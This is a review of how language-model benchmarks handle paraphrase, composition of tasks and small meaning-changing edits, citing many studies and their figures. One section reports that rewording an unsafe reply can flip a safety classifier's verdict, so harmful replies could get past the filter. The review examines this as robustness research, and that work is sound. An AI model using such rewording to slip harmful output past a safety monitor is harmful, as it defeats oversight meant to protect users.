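| Model | All 129 groups | 125 groups, after removal |
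|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 (95.3%), 1st | 123 (98.4%), 1st |
| GPT-4o | 122 (94.6%), 2nd | 119 (95.2%), 4th |
| Claude Haiku | 121 (93.8%), 3rd | 121 (96.8%), 2nd |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 (93.0%), 4th | 120 (96.0%), 3rd |

In the original ranking, each model was only one group ahead of the next, and GPT-4o lost three groups. It had given the expected answer to three of the flagged paraphrases, and Thomas and Thomas conclude that these faulty items had inflated its score. They may be right, since a model that remembers the original problem may give the original answer to a garbled version. But the audit only removes paraphrases that most of the panel failed, so disagreeing with the majority can only hurt a model's score. If the three paraphrases were valid, GPT-4o lost its place because it understood them better than the others did.

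At least one flagged group may have been valid. In the original problem, an activity lasts 0.5 hours a day for seven days, and the answer is 10 × 0.5 × 7 = 35. The paraphrase says 30 minutes a day, and all four models calculated 10 × 30 × 7 = 2,100. Thomas and Thomas describe the fault as a missing unit. The paraphrase was faulty if it dropped the words "per hour" from the rate. But if it only changed half an hour to 30 minutes, it was valid and all four models failed to convert the units, which is the kind of failure the test is meant to find.

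Such false alarms also seem common in another benchmark. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a set of questions about facts from Wikipedia and reviewed by hand every fact for which four leading models all failed at least one question. Of these 237 facts, only 43 (18%) had a faulty question. Deleting all 237 would have removed 194 sound facts and made the benchmark easier. Their rule is looser than the FormInv audit's, which also requires the models to have passed another version first.

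The audit also misses faults that do not change the models' answers. Thomas and Thomas read 40 of the MathCheck groups by hand and found four faulty paraphrases, none of which the audit had flagged. One changed "four times as old as" to "four times more than", which strictly means five times, but the models still gave the expected answer, so there was no disagreement to detect. In a separate trial, the audit caught eight of nine deliberately wrong rewordings, missing the ninth because the original statement and the wrong version were both false. The audit is therefore best used to decide which paraphrases to read first, with a random sample of the unflagged ones read as well.

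### What rewording does to benchmark scores

Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models on paraphrased versions of six multiple-choice benchmarks, and scores mostly fell. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases, five did about the same and one did better. They scored each model 1,000 times, picking a random wording of every question each time, and compared its original score with the range of those scores. With thousands of questions the range is narrow, so even a small drop counts as "worse".

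The rankings barely changed. Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95% of pairs of models kept their order. However, the models' average scores ranged from 24%, about what guessing would give, to 87%, so most pairs had scores that were far apart. A high τ over that range does not show that the ranking is reliable for two models a point apart. The MathCheck ranking changed over three groups.

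Averages also hide changes on individual questions. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on questions that require a written answer: 1,129 from SimpleQA (short factual questions), 511 from TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500 (competition mathematics). They set the models to give the same output each time for the same input, to keep random variation out of the comparison. For GPT-4.1, the results were:

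| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions whose verdict varied with the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 30% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 8% |

GPT-4.1's average on SimpleQA moved by less than a point, although the verdict varied on almost a third of the questions, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Verdicts on the two factual benchmarks can be "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so some of this variation is between a wrong answer and no answer. That must be the main cause of the variation for the small model Qwen-3 1.7B, whose verdict varied on 47% of SimpleQA questions although it was right on only about 1%.

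On GSM8K, average accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points for all 13 models, strong or weak. A few percent of faulty paraphrases would produce a similarly uniform drop, and the human check does not rule out a fault rate of 2% to 8%. Faghih and colleagues report that their conclusions held under stricter checking with several judges, which counts against this explanation. Still, when all models lose about the same amount, it is worth rereading the paraphrases before attributing the drop to the models.

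### Facts that models store but do not recall

Some questions about a fact are harder for a model than others, even if it has learned the fact. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the text leading up to the fact and asked it to supply the missing name, date or other detail. They then asked four questions without that text and counted the fact as known only if the model answered all four correctly more than half the time. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall about 26% to 34% when they had to answer without reasoning first. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11% or 12%.

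Those failures are easy to mistake for sensitivity to paraphrase. Two of the four questions reverse the direction of the source text. For example, Bobby Paterson was the bassist who formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. A direct question asks for the bassist, and a reverse question asks for the band. The two questions concern the same fact but have different answers, so they are not paraphrases. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% in reverse. Recall was also lower for rarer facts. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited.

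Each question also had a true paraphrase in more conversational language. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing success rates on the two phrasings, across all models, with and without reasoning, and found no significant difference. Calderon and Yona's (2026) shorter account of the work, also called *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, lists phrasing among the things that make recall harder, but these tests do not support that.

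The result is compatible with that of Faghih and colleagues. The 104 tests compare overall success rates, which can stay level while answers to individual questions change in both directions, as they did for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. Calderon and colleagues had also run each question through a model with access to a search engine and dropped the whole fact if any of its questions proved ambiguous. This filtering may have removed the wordings most likely to cause trouble. The newest models in either study are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which later models have overtaken.

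### Safety classifiers

Rewording can also change the verdict of a safety classifier, a model that decides whether another model's reply is safe. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open classifiers from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. Each classifier scores a reply from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5. The researchers counted how often at least one paraphrase of a reply fell on the other side of the threshold.

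This happened less than 1% of the time when a classifier had scored the original reply at 0.75 or above, but between 36% and 75% of the time, depending on the classifier, when the score was 0.25 or below. Taken at face value, these figures mean that rewording a harmful reply could often get it past the filter.

The evidence for that is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Pinneri and Louizos used the same small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to write the paraphrases and to approve them. If it toned down offensive replies as it reworded them, some of the changed verdicts would be correct. The test may also have included few unsafe replies, since figures such as 75.00% and 35.71% are what three out of four and five out of 14 would give.

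Their opening example shows how loosely people use the word "paraphrase". One classifier scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, wrongly calling the second unsafe. The two are not paraphrases, because the second adds that the conversation is unsafe. But both are harmless refusals, so the pair is still a sound invariance test.

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the classifiers to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score, which cut the rate of changed verdicts by 58% on average. When the target score was the plain average of the paraphrases' scores, the classifiers drifted towards calling everything safe, which made them consistent but less accurate. A more cautious target avoided this, but the gains did not carry over fully to new styles such as legal jargon and pirate talk. In those styles, the rate of changed verdicts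 on replies first rated confidently safe rose after training, from 6% to 10% for Llama Guard and from 19% to 27% for Granite Guardian.

### A checklist for accepting a paraphrase

Reviewers should judge a paraphrase before they see how models answer it. Reviewers who relied on model answers would have misjudged both examples here, which come from Thomas and Thomas. GPT-4o answered the good paraphrase incorrectly, and the models gave the expected answer to the faulty one.

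- **Good example:** "Is it true that every natural number divides zero?" becomes "Does zero have every natural number as a divisor?"
- **Faulty example:** Grace weighs 125, and Alex weighs 2 less than 4 times as much. In the paraphrase, Alex's weight is "twice as much less 2 than twice the doubled weight of Grace".

A paraphrase that fails any of these checks needs rewriting or should be dropped.

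| Check | Good example | Faulty example |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the paraphrase without looking at the original. Is the answer the same? | Yes. Any number times zero is zero, so every number is a divisor of zero. | No. Doubling 125 three times and taking away 2 gives 998. The original gives 498. |
| Are all the quantities, units and conditions still there? | Yes. It still covers every natural number. | No. Four times Grace's weight has become eight times. |
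| Does everything keep its role? | Yes. The number still divides zero, and not the reverse. | Yes. Alex's weight still depends on Grace's. |
| Do words such as "if", "all", "must" and "before" keep their force? | Yes. "Every" remains. | It contains none. |
| Could a careful reader understand it differently? | Some textbooks do not count zero as a divisor, but that affects both wordings equally. | Yes. The sentence is barely grammatical, and the reader has to guess the order of the steps. |
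| Does it ask for the same kind of answer? | Yes, a yes or no. | Yes, a weight. |
| Is the wording different enough to test anything? | Yes. Only four of its nine words appear in the original. | Yes. |
| Decision | Accept | Reject |

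## Combining tasks that a model can do singly

In a composition, the model has to handle several tasks at once, but each task is unchanged. Even a capable model scores somewhat lower on compositions than on the individual tasks, so evaluators have to work out how large a drop to expect.

Evaluators can combine tasks in a chain or put independent tasks in one prompt. In a chain, the model applies one task, *g*, to the result of another, *f*. In the books problem with the 300 mm shelf, *f* finds the total thickness and *g* subtracts it from the shelf's length, so the answer is *g*(*f*(*x*)). If the model gets a total of 190 mm instead of 188 mm, it will answer 110 mm instead of 112 mm, even if it subtracts correctly. When the tasks are independent, no answer depends on another, so a competent model should do each task as well as it did alone. Evaluators can check this by scoring the tasks separately.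 If they count only prompts with every answer right, they have to allow for accumulated errors, as they do with a chain.

### SCAN and the compositionality gap

*Generalization without systematicity*, by Lake and Baroni, introduced SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands in a miniature language into sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice and run" becomes JUMP JUMP RUN. Lake and Baroni trained their networks from scratch, so they knew exactly which combinations each one had seen.

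The results depended on which commands were held back for testing. With a random selection, the networks scored about 100%, according to *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019). A typical test command was "look around left twice and jump right twice". This combination was new but not very demanding, because both halves had appeared in training with other partners. In a harder version, the networks learned "jump" only as a single word, along with every kind of command for the other verbs, and then had to carry out "jump twice" or "walk and jump". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that they did very badly on this, and also on commands that needed longer sequences of actions than any in training.

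Nobody has such a complete record of what a large language model has read, so later researchers tested the parts instead. In 2022, Press and colleagues asked models of the GPT-3 family two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and also asked each step separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, describe the finding: the models consistently failed on combinations of steps that they could do independently. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap:

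compositionality gap = (cases with every part right and the combination wrong) / (cases with every part right)

If a model answers both parts of 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and gets the combination right for 60 of those 80, its compositionality gap is 20/80, or 25%. The other 20 questions do not count, because the model may have lacked one of the facts. Unlike ZEST's composition scores, this measure compares each combination with its own parts. It can still overstate how often the model fails to combine facts it knows, because the model may have answered some parts correctly by luck.

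### Two-step tasks in later models

Khandelwal and Pavlick built 18 two-step tasks. One goes from a book to its author to the author's birth year, another from a word to its opposite to the Spanish for that opposite, and a third adds 100 to a number and doubles the result. They compared models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each:

| Comparison | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% to 39% |
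| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% to 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3, then the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% to 31% |
| GPT-4o, then the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% to 18% |

Larger models did better, but the gains shrank as size increased, and there was no improvement between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the instruction-tuned version with 405 billion. Reasoning before answering seems to help more than increasing size. But GPT-4o and o4-mini may differ in other ways, and OpenAI has not published enough about them for Khandelwal and Pavlick to isolate the cause.

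Some of these failures may have had little to do with combining steps, because the prompts contained ten worked examples and no instruction. A model that saw *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* paired with 1971 had to work out that 1971 was the author's year of birth. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap remained but shrank faster with model size and with reasoning, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it. They left the OpenAI models out of this version because those models' replies were harder to grade, so the figures of 49% and 18% apply only to prompts without instructions.

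Wrong answers to a combined task can show which step a model missed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests three small models on 20 chains of facts. Together, the models correctly answered 119 of the 120 single-step questions but only 35 of the 60 combined ones. When they were wrong, they typically stopped one step early, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

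Examples in the prompt can make the same mistake more likely. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, used one symbol to mean "replace each word with its opposite" and another to mean "swap the words". With both symbols, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor". Adding examples of the combined task helped, but adding examples of the single tasks usually made the models worse at combining them. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples of each single task rose from 2 to 30. The models often matched the question to the examples of one single task and did only that task. Most of the 12 models were older open ones, but the result is a reason to keep the number of examples fixed when comparing combined tasks with single ones.

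### Finding the intermediate answer or going straight to the result

Khandelwal and Pavlick also studied how the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached its correct answers. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and a method called the logit lens translates its internal state after each layer into words. When the task was to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers, before the Spanish word, but when it was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared.

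Most examples (82%) showed either a strong trace of the intermediate answer or almost none. The strength of the trace was only weakly related to accuracy (*r*² = 0.22 across tasks), so the model could be right whether it went through the intermediate answer or directly to the result. How the model represents words as points in a numerical space better predicted which route it took. It tended to go directly to the result where a single fixed shift in that space moved most inputs close to their answers (*r*² = 0.65).

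To check that the intermediate answers affected the final answer, Khandelwal and Pavlick copied the internal state from one input into the processing of another. In the antonym tasks, this made the original answer much less likely and the copied input's answer more likely. The evidence for the direct route is weaker, since a model may hold the director's name in a form that the logit lens cannot read.

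A correct answer to a chain is therefore weak evidence that the model combined two facts, since it may have read the film's title and the director's birth year on the same page. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the answer, the United States, from her name alone. They excluded questions in which the starting point and the answer might have appeared together in training.

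Using invented facts removes this shortcut. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts and then asking questions that combined them. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real.

These experiments required an answer without written reasoning. Newer models are better at this but are still far from reliable. A post from January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, includes questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones, while Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%.

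The second step seems to be harder. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), a model's lower layers find the intermediate answer, and its upper layers then have to use it to look up the second fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that the upper layers often fail to use a correct intermediate answer. A model that writes the intermediate answer down can process it again from the first layer, which may be why the reasoning models had smaller gaps.

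Models can still fail to combine facts when the prompt contains them. In a test from *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt lists three people's birth years and which other people were born in the same years, and the model must give the birth year of one of the others. Guessing would score 33.3%. The best models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Evaluators who report a score on chains should therefore state whether the model could reason in writing before it answered.

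### Independent tasks in one prompt

Models that reason in writing have a different difficulty when several tasks share a prompt. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) studied it in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, using eight models and eight datasets. The datasets included a set of integrals, one-word factual questions, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

For each model, Li and colleagues kept only the tasks it solved alone in three out of three attempts. They joined these tasks in groups of 3, 6, 10 or 20, always from the same dataset, and asked the model to answer them in order. A model with an 80% chance of solving a task will still solve it three times running about half the time, so some of the selected tasks were ones the model did not solve reliably. They therefore measured accuracy on single tasks again in fresh runs and compared accuracy on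 the groups with that result.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, run at medium reasoning effort, scored about 7 percentage points lower on GPQA-Diamond when ten tasks shared a prompt. If it would have solved nearly all of these tasks alone, its accuracy in the combined prompt would be about 93% per task. If its errors were also independent, it would get all ten right only about 48% of the time. The smaller open models lost more, and three trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning lost the most.

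The loss looks much smaller on the full benchmark, which includes questions the models sometimes or always miss. With six random questions per prompt, Opus 5 fell from 89.5% to 88.7%, and Qwen3.8 27B, a recent open model, from 83.2% to 79.2%. An R1-trained model with 7 billion parameters fell from 49.1% to 23.6%. Opus 5's loss may be smaller here because the groups were smaller than in the ten-task result, and because gains on questions it often misses could offset losses on the others. The 7-point loss better measures whether a model can still do a task when it is combined with others, while the 0.9-point loss is closer to what a user would notice.

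Accuracy did not generally fall on the two datasets that need little reasoning. On one of them, StrategyQA, one model's accuracy rose from 58.9% to 65.6% when questions were combined in groups of six. On the other, the one-word questions, one model's measured accuracy fell from 81.5% to 28.6%, but the model had often stopped using the required answer format, so the grading program could not read its replies. Formatting failures and replies that ran out of space were rare on most of the other datasets.

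### Less reasoning for each task

Li and colleagues labelled each task with a tag so that they could find the part of the model's reasoning that dealt with it. If *T*(1) is the number of reasoning tokens a model spends on a task alone and *T*(*k*) is the number it spends on the same task in a group of *k*, then approximately

*T*(*k*) / *T*(1) = *k*^*m*

The median exponent *m* was −0.54, which means that reasoning per task falls roughly with the square root of the group size. For Qwen3.8 27B, the median was only −0.15. These exponents imply the following amounts of reasoning per task, as a share of what the model spends on one task alone:

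| Tasks in the prompt | Median exponent, −0.54 | Qwen3.8 27B, −0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 85% |
| 6 | 38% | 76% |
| 10 | 29% | 71% |
| 20 | 20% | 64% |

At the median exponent, a model does less than three times as much reasoning for ten tasks as for one. The exponents come only from the seven open-weight models. For Opus 5, Li and colleagues report total output, which fell by 18% per task in groups of six, so its reasoning per task probably shrinks less than it would at the median exponent.

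Each task lost about the same fraction of its reasoning, but the tasks that needed long reasoning failed most. Li and colleagues attribute this to models reasoning more than they need to on easy tasks. For example, a model that normally uses 1,500 tokens on a task that needs 500 would use about 570 in a group of six and still succeed. If it normally uses 5,000 tokens on a task that needs 4,000, it would use 1,900 in the group and fail.

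To test this, they gave the models single tasks again but cut off the reasoning at the length it had reached in the group. Accuracy fell in the same pattern, most of all on tasks that need long reasoning, so too little reasoning can produce the pattern even with no other tasks in the prompt. But cutting the reasoning off abruptly lowered accuracy more than the models' own shortening did.

Shorter reasoning also does not fully explain the loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues compared OLMo 3 7B after three stages of training, and its reasoning shortened at similar rates in all three. After the last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model lost much less accuracy for the same reduction in reasoning length. Tasks that need long reasoning also tend to be harder, and distraction may reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. Testing a model that kept its full reasoning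 in a crowded prompt would help separate these explanations.

For a given model, tasks that failed at one group size tended to fail at others too (a correlation of 0.81, after correction for noise). Between models, the correlation was only 0.24, so the tasks that are vulnerable for one model are a poor guide to those that are vulnerable for another. Most models also reasoned less about tasks near the end of the prompt and did worse on them. Evaluators should therefore vary the order of the tasks, or they may mistake the effect of position for a difference between tasks.

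### How much loss to expect

Many composition tests record only whether the model succeeded at the whole combination. Evaluators can then compare the result with an independence baseline, the score expected if errors on the parts were unrelated. They also use this baseline for families of paraphrases.

In *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that operate web pages, using artificial pages assembled from ten basic components, such as a button to click, a login form or a table to read. Each page had three to eight components, and the model had to handle all of them correctly. As the number of components rose from three to eight, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 97% to 46%, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 85% to 19%.

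If a model handles each component correctly with probability *q*, and errors are unrelated, it completes a three-component page with probability *q*³ and an eight-component page with probability *q*⁸. The baseline at eight components is therefore the score at three, raised to the power 8/3:

| | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed with three components | 97% | 85% |
| Implied success per component | 99.0% | 94.7% |
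| Baseline for eight components | 92% | 65% |
| Observed with eight components | 46% | 19% |
| Success per component that would explain the observed score | 90.7% | 81.3% |

GPT-4o-mini should have lost about 5 points but lost 51. To explain a drop that large, its error rate on each component would have to rise from 1% to more than 9%.

Chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Each score comes from 100 tasks, so GPT-4o-mini's true success rate at three components could be as low as about 92%. Even then, its predicted rate at eight components would be 79%. The same calculation predicts 49% for Qwen3-8B.

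The baseline also assumes unrelated errors and equal difficulty. Errors may well be related, for example because a confusing layout causes several mistakes on the same page. If mistakes cluster on a few pages, more pages have none, so the expected score at eight components would be higher than the baseline and the shortfall would be larger.

Equal difficulty is the more doubtful assumption. The 100 tasks at each size are only ten combinations of components, with ten randomized versions of each. If Li, Liu and colleagues' program drew the combinations at random, there is about a one in four chance that at least one of the ten components was missing from all the three-component pages. A component that a model could not handle would then have no effect on the three-component results but spoil most of the eight-component pages. The larger Qwen3-14B scored 25.3% lower with eight components than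 with seven, a big drop for one extra component that may be a sign of uneven difficulty. Evaluators could avoid the problem by building each large page from a smaller one and recording success on every component.

### Splitting the work

If models fail because they are given too much at once, dividing the work should help. Li, Liu and colleagues had the model split each page into its components, solve them one at a time, and use the successful attempts as examples when it returned to the full page. With eight components, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 46% to 88% and Qwen3-8B's from 19% to 61%, close to the baselines of 92% and 65%.

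However, the method also let the model try each component up to three times and tested the attempts on a simulated page. Retries and tests would probably have helped on the undivided page too, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to splitting.

Splitting tasks into groups can also reduce the amount of reasoning. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues put robust tasks in large groups and vulnerable ones in small groups or alone. This used 43% fewer tokens than solving tasks one by one, with no loss of accuracy, averaged over every dataset except AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems that nearly all had to be solved alone. But they first had to measure how each task fared in groups. When they instead predicted this from the text of the question, Opus 5 saved almost no tokens and its accuracy fell by 2 points.

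*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studied a more general way of dividing work. A harness is the software around a model that determines what each call to the model contains. The paper's main harness keeps long documents outside the prompt and lets the model write short programs that send pieces of the documents to fresh model calls.

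On eight benchmarks with long documents, the harness raised Qwen3.8-27B's average score from 30.5 to 46.1. About half of that gain comes from one benchmark, a search through roughly 456 million tokens of text, where the score rose from 0 to 64.8. An ordinary prompt can't hold that much text, so the harness made the task possible. On the other seven, the average rose from 34.8 to 43.4. The harness lets a model divide a problem, but the model still has to divide it well. With an older and weaker model, Qwen3-30B, the same harness lowered the average over all eight benchmarks from 22.6 to 15.3.

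Zhang and colleagues then tested sequences of tasks. They took a version of Qwen3.8-27B that they had trained to use the harness, and chose 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time. They arranged these in sequences of four, in which each correct answer unlocked the next task but was not otherwise needed for it. If success on each task were independent of the others, the model should complete 0.975⁴, or about 90%, of the sequences, and more than that because it had two attempts at each task. It completed 55.2%.

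The model usually worked through all four tasks in one growing record. After further training to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of the harness, it completed 77.5%. A hint to work this way, without the training, lowered the rate to 47.2%. The measured success rate on single tasks may be somewhat too high, since Zhang and colleagues chose tasks that the model had done well on. But the true rate would have to be as low as about 86% to explain the result of 55.2%, even without counting the second attempts.

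Whether a score obtained with a harness measures the model or the whole system depends partly on what divides the work. If an engineer's program always sends one task per call, the model never receives a composition, and the score shows only that the system can handle one. If the model decides how to divide the work, that decision is part of the ability under test, but the score still measures the model and harness together. The same harness helped one Qwen model and hurt another, so the result can't be attributed to either part alone. To support a claim about the model, evaluators should also report its score on the undivided prompt, with the same number of attempts and a similar token limit. To support a claim about a product, they should test the model with the harness that customers will use.

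## Changing the meaning with a small edit

When a model gives the original answer to a semantic flip, the error counts against it only if a careful reader could understand the new question and work out its answer.

### Writing a flip

Each of these edits to the books problem breaks one requirement for a good flip:

| Requirement | Faulty edit | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change as few words as possible | Rewrite the problem about stacks of tiles, with new numbers | A wrong answer could come from the new wording |
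| Change the correct answer | Move the books from a shelf to a table | The total is still 188 mm, so a model that ignores the edit passes |
| Keep the text natural | Make the third book 55 mm thinner than the second | The third book would be −5 mm thick, and a sensible reader would suspect a misprint |
| Keep the new answer checkable | Say that the third book is *not* 5 mm thinner than the second | Its thickness could be almost anything, so no total is correct |

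Changing "thinner" to "thicker" meets all four requirements. It also leaves the problem about as hard as before, which not all small edits do. The MATH-Perturb benchmark edits competition problems so that the usual method no longer works. Even the human reader scored lower on ZEST's flips.

A flip can change the instruction, the input or the rules for drawing conclusions:

| What changes | Original | Flip | Correct answer |
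|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Is this review *favourable*? "I would happily watch it again." | Is this review *unfavourable*? (same review) | Yes, then no |
| Input | The third book is 5 mm *thinner* than the second. | The third book is 5 mm *thicker* than the second. | 188 mm, then 198 mm |
| Rules in force | Lamp A is on exactly when lamp B is off. Answer "yes" if lamp A is on in *at least one* possible arrangement. | The same, but answer "yes" only if lamp A is on in *every* possible arrangement. | Yes, then no |

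A writer can check a reworded instruction once for all its inputs, but has to check a flipped instruction against each input to make sure the answer changes. They can also change the rules and keep the facts and the question the same. If the rules are formal enough, a program can work out the new answer.

### Contrast sets

Researchers had long used pairs of nearly identical sentences to test language software. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed making them a routine part of every dataset, because ordinary test questions reflect their writers' habits. In one collection of inference problems, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear when the second sentence follows from the first. A model can exploit that pattern, and new questions collected the same way would contain it too. A small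 edit can change the correct answer while leaving such cues in place, so a model that relies on them will get the edited question wrong.

Gardner and colleagues advised a dataset's authors to list the abilities it should test, draw items from the test set and edit them by hand. They advised against looking at a model's answers while editing, because the edits would drift towards that model's weaknesses. For most of the ten datasets they tried, an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits took about 17 to 50 hours. Edits to grammatical analyses took about 15 minutes each.

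Changing "once" to "before" in the statement that a colonel "followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" reverses the order of events. Other edits were longer, such as changing several phrases in a film review. Some did not reverse the meaning, including edits that added reasoning steps to questions in DROP, a set of questions about numbers and events in a passage. The model tested scored 67.5 on those edits and 47.3 on edits that changed the order of events, which is a good reason to label each edit by type.

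On four datasets, researchers who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original questions and their edited versions:

| Dataset and task | Model, original | Model, edited | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref: whom or what does a passage refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
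| ROPES: what does a passage imply about a new situation? | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

The models, which date from around 2019, lost more points than people did on every dataset. But on Quoref, people also lost 6.8 points, compared with 15.1 for the model, so part of the model's loss there may come from harder or less clear questions.

The most revealing result came from a parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence belong together. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the final phrase belongs with "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs with "demanded". The parser got 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones right, but it got both sentences in a pair right only 17.3% of the time. If its results on the two versions were independent, that figure would be about 30%. A parser that made the same choice regardless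 of the final phrase would get exactly one sentence in each pair right, and the figures imply that this parser got exactly one right in about three-quarters of the pairs.

### Misleading instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, asked whether models use the instruction at all. They wrote more than 30 instructions for an inference task. Some described the task properly, some described a different task, such as judging whether a text was sports news, and others were irrelevant remarks about fish stock or Middle English.

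After training on the same few examples, models did as well with irrelevant remarks and at least some misleading instructions as they did with proper instructions. The examples weaken this evidence, however, because they gave the correct answers for the inference task whatever the instruction was. Training therefore rewarded models for learning inference and ignoring misleading instructions.

The results without any examples are more informative. T0++, a model with 11 billion parameters trained to follow instructions, scored 78% on inference both when asked "Are we justified in saying" the second sentence and when asked whether the text was grammatical. If it had judged the grammar, its answers would have matched the correct inference answers only 52.7% of the time. Even so, T0++ did better on average with proper instructions than with any other kind, which was not true of two related models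 trained on fewer datasets.

Webson and Pavlick found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72% when the only instruction was a remark about Middle English inflections. Two years later, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave that prompt to people in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, and they scored 79%. The researchers had picked easy examples, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. But when people see two sentences and a question mark, they evidently assume the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, and a model that does the same has not made a mistake.

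Misleading instructions produced a different result. Webson, Loo and colleagues chose sentence pairs for which the misleading instruction and the inference task had opposite answers, so switching between the two reversed the correct answer. In one passage, a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe. The sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck" shares many words with the passage but does not follow from it. When asked whether the two share many words, a person who follows the instruction answers "yes", while a model that does inference anyway answers "no".

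People mostly followed the instruction. T0++ and Flan-T5, a similar model from Google, often did inference anyway, and GPT-3.5 did so less often. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but its behavior varied widely between instructions. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people judged the meaning, while GPT-4 did inference every time. The comparison with people was needed to show which of the models' behaviors were faults.

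### Repeating an answer after "not"

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (October 2026) reported the largest recent test of changing a question's meaning by adding a negation. They drew on six benchmarks: PopQA and RippleEdits for facts, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds for reasoning about invented people and places, and GQA and PTR for questions about images. They used grammatical rules to insert "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into each question, so that "What is the capital of India?" became, for example, "What is never the capital of India?"

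This produced 126,756 pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then checked whether each negated question was grammatical and unambiguous and whether the negation applied to the whole question. It rejected 17%, leaving 105,048. Most of the rejected pairs used "never", which can change the question because it can also mean "at no time".

Yoon and colleagues put the original and negated questions to eight models separately, using the half of the pairs reserved for testing. The models answered about 32% to 54% of the originals correctly, and only those cases counted. GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the answer to the negated question differed from the answer to the original, and its judgments matched people's 98% of the time in a sample. The averages below give each benchmark equal weight. Two models could not process images, so the last column compares all eight on the four text benchmarks. It was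 calculated from the published results.

| Model | Answer changed | Answer repeated | Answer changed, text benchmarks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.1% | 60.9% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.4% | 52.6% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6% | 37.4% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52.9% | 47.1% | 48.9% |
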